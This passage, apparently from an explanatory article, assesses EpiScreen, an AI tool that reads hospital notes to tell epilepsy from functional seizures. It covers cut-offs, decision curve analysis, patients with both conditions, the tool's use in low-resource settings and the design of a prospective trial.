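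Working with odds is a quicker way to get the same results. A patient with functional seizures is about 6.6 times (0.59 / 0.09) as likely to get the functional label as a patient with epilepsy, so the label multiplies the odds of functional seizures by 6.6, whatever they were before. In the first clinic, the odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) to about 0.73, which is a probability of 42%. An epilepsy label is weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of epilepsy by only about 2.2 (0.91 / 0.41), because 41% of patients with functional seizures also get it.

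A different cut-off would change these figures. The next table gives a rough estimate for the clinic where 10% of patients have functional seizures. The estimate assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide.

| Cut-off for the "functional" label | Epilepsy recognised | Functional seizures recognised | "Functional" labels | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
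| Strict | 98% | 31% | 49 | 63% |
| As in Boston | 91% | 59% | 140 | 42% |
| Loose | 77% | 80% | 287 | 28% |

A strict cut-off makes a label of functional seizures more trustworthy but misses more than two thirds of cases. A loose cut-off finds most cases but also wrongly flags 207 people who have epilepsy. A hospital might reasonably use both, the loose cut-off to choose whom to monitor early and the strict one to prompt a medication review.

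### From a label to a decision

The right cut-off depends on how the harms compare. Suppose a neurologist thinks that wrongly stopping one epilepsy patient's drugs is as bad as leaving nine people with functional seizures on drugs they don't need. Stopping drugs is then worthwhile only if the chance of functional seizures is above 90%, because at 90% the benefit to nine patients only equals the harm to one. An early video-EEG carries much less risk. If the neurologist would accept three unnecessary early tests to reach one patient with functional seizures sooner, the threshold is 25%.

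Josephson and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which builds such judgements into the evaluation of a model. It calculates a net benefit:

net benefit = (right labels − wrong labels × t / (1 − t)) / all patients

Here *t* is the threshold, and *t* / (1 − *t*) is the weight of a wrong label, which is 1/3 for a threshold of 25% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. In the clinic where 10% have functional seizures, using the Boston cut-off to choose patients for early testing gives (59 − 81 × 1/3) / 1,000, or 0.032. This is equivalent to 32 well-chosen early tests per 1,000 patients and no unnecessary ones. Using the same labels to stop drugs gives (59 − 81 × 9) / 1,000, or −0.67, which is far worse than the score of zero for ignoring EpiScreen.

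Stopping drugs on the label alone would do more harm than good even in the clinic where half the patients have functional seizures, with a net benefit of (295 − 45 × 9) / 1,000, or −0.11. The strict cut-off would make the net benefit there slightly positive. The weights are invented, and a neurologist who worried less about stopping drugs would get different answers. But the calculation supports Zhou and colleagues' first proposal, deciding who to monitor first, much better than it supports any plan to change treatment before the test.

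Their second proposal is reasonable if "review" means a proper reassessment, in which the neurologist could retake the history, ask for a phone video and check why each drug was prescribed. According to Practical Neurology's summary, the American guideline already recommends using the history, the semiology and video-EEG to look for epilepsy in people with functional seizures. EpiScreen could prompt this reassessment but can't replace it. Josephson and colleagues also warn of automation bias, where clinicians rely on a recommendation and stop using their own judgement. A busy neurologist might be tempted to accept EpiScreen's label without reassessing the patient.

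### Patients missing from the tests

Zhou and colleagues excluded patients with both conditions, who are too common for a clinic to ignore. Iyer and colleagues graded the evidence for epilepsy in their 460 patients with functional seizures:

| Evidence of epilepsy as well | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely: no evidence | 285 | 62% |
| Possible: suggested by the history | 53 | 12% |
| Probable: supported by test results | 72 | 16% |
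| Clinically established: strong evidence, but no video-EEG of an epileptic seizure | 5 | 1% |
| Documented: an epileptic seizure recorded on EEG | 45 | 10% |

About 11% almost certainly had both conditions, or 27% if the "probable" group is included. These patients came to a specialist clinic, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

When a patient has both epilepsy and functional seizures, doctors need to know which attacks are epileptic. In an ILAE podcast, Kerr gave the example of someone with epileptic discharges on the EEG and attacks at night, whose daytime attacks are known to be functional. Kerr might treat the night attacks as epilepsy and try not to overtreat the daytime ones. EpiScreen gives each patient only one label, and either label would be half wrong here. Iyer described a related problem in the same podcast. Once a patient has an epilepsy diagnosis, doctors often assume that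 any new type of attack is also epileptic and raise the dose of antiseizure medication. An "epilepsy" label from EpiScreen would encourage them to do this.

Zhou and colleagues could retrain EpiScreen to detect epilepsy and functional seizures separately. The model could then indicate both conditions or neither, which would also help with patients who have fainted or had a migraine. The team would need to put the excluded patients back into the training data and find enough people with other kinds of attack.

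EpiScreen also hasn't been tested on outpatients at a first visit. Every patient in the study had a discharge summary from a hospital stay, while many people waiting for video-EEG have only seen a neurologist in a clinic. Their notes may be shorter and contain fewer test results, which were among the strongest influences on EpiScreen in Boston. The typical patient also differs in age and sex. Iyer and colleagues' patients had a median age of 34 and 78% were women, while EpiScreen's two cohorts were older and had slightly more men than women. Zhou and colleagues should check how well EpiScreen works for young women.

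### Hospitals with few neurologists

Zhou and colleagues write that EpiScreen could be especially useful in "resource-limited regions". Neurologists are scarce in some of these regions. Josephson and colleagues report that Africa has between 1 and 3 neurologists for every 10 million people, while the United States has one for every 36,000, or about 280 per 10 million. But EpiScreen is used after referral to a neurologist, so patients who can't see one won't have the notes it needs.

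A lack of detailed electronic notes is a bigger obstacle to using EpiScreen than a lack of computing power, because a hospital that keeps brief paper notes would have nothing to put into the system. The roadmap describes high-performance computers as costly and hard to obtain in poorer countries, but that concern applies mostly to developing models from brain scans, EEG recordings and genetic data. EpiScreen processes text, and one good graphics processor can run its 32-billion-parameter versions.

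*Functional/dissociative seizures in a single women's rehabilitation center in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia* describes a centre with no video-EEG, where trained staff lived alongside the residents and saw their attacks repeatedly. In six cases they observed long attacks with irregular movements, little confusion afterwards and a close link to emotional triggers. The report treats these as suspected functional seizures, and the evidence can't support a firmer diagnosis without an EEG. Staff like these could more easily answer a short list of questions about the attacks than write a thousand words of hospital notes.

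That approach has already had some success. Josephson and colleagues describe AI tools that identify convulsive epilepsy using questionnaires adapted to local cultures. With these tools, health workers without specialist training have diagnosed it accurately in several parts of Africa. The tools rely on information that people there can provide, though they don't solve EpiScreen's problem, since finding convulsive epilepsy is different from recognising functional seizures.

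Even in a hospital with detailed electronic notes, EpiScreen could repeat other doctors' mistakes. *Electroclinical Dissociation in Generalized Epilepsy* explains that where video-EEG is scarce, doctors often take epileptic discharges between attacks as proof that every attack is epileptic. Notes written on that assumption would probably make EpiScreen more likely to predict epilepsy. If it were retrained on local diagnoses, it would learn the same assumption unless the hospital had enough video-EEG to correct those diagnoses.

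Josephson and colleagues warn that taking a tool to another country without careful preparation can be harmful, especially in poorer regions where people may quickly come to rely on it. EpiScreen's cut-off did not transfer between Boston and Minnesota, so the tool would need at least as much checking in Addis Ababa. Josephson and colleagues recommend federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. This might help small hospitals pool their few confirmed cases.

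The claim is more convincing for a rural American hospital that has electronic notes in English and a visiting neurologist but no monitoring unit. EpiScreen could help the neurologist decide which patients should make a long journey for video-EEG. The hospital would still need some cases with confirmed diagnoses to set the cut-off, but the centre that does its monitoring could provide them.

### A trial that could show a benefit

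Zhou and colleagues say their next step is a prospective test, which would follow new patients over time. Their preprint doesn't mention a registered trial. Such trials are rare in this field. When Josephson and colleagues searched the PubMed database up to the end of October 2025, they found only one epilepsy AI tool that researchers had tested in a randomised trial, a program that searches notes for people who might benefit from surgery. They also found a published plan for a trial of AI that helps choose a first antiseizure drug.

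A good trial of EpiScreen could have two stages. In the first, several hospitals would enrol every adult referred for video-EEG, including those with both conditions or neither. EpiScreen would process each patient's notes on the day of referral. Researchers would record its prediction before the test and hide it from the patient's neurologist and the specialists reading the video-EEG. Using only notes written before the test would also largely prevent leaked diagnoses, because those notes couldn't contain the video-EEG result.

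Some patients won't have an attack during monitoring. Leaving them out would make the sample unrepresentative, so the researchers should follow them for perhaps a year and have specialists agree on the most likely diagnosis. They would need about 93 patients with functional seizures to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that EpiScreen recognises. If a quarter of those referred have functional seizures, the researchers would have to enrol about 370 people.

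The second stage would test whether using EpiScreen helps. It would be better to have whole hospitals start using it at different times, in random order, and to measure the wait for everyone on the list. Randomly assigning patients within one hospital could mislead because they share a queue. Patients in the EpiScreen group would move ahead of those in the comparison group, so EpiScreen would appear to save time even if the average wait stayed the same.

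The comparison hospitals should already follow the American Academy of Neurology's advice, including asking for phone videos. Kerr says a home video is very informative even without an EEG. If usual care left out these videos, which are easy to get, the trial would overestimate what EpiScreen adds.

The main outcome in a study of EpiScreen should be the time from referral to a correct diagnosis. The researchers should also record which antiseizure drugs each patient takes a year later and why, since taking topiramate for migraine doesn't indicate a misdiagnosis. Other useful outcomes are the time until therapy starts, emergency visits, injuries, and how often doctors wrongly stop an epilepsy patient's drugs.

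That last count matters because deaths would be too rare to compare. Each year, 3,000 of the roughly two to three million Americans with epilepsy die suddenly. At that rate, a trial with 500 epilepsy patients would have about one such death a year at most, although the risk is higher for people with frequent convulsions. The trial could easily find no difference in deaths even if there were a real danger.

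The University of Minnesota could begin the first stage soon. It has a waiting list and models trained on its own notes, and its neurologists would not have to change how they work.
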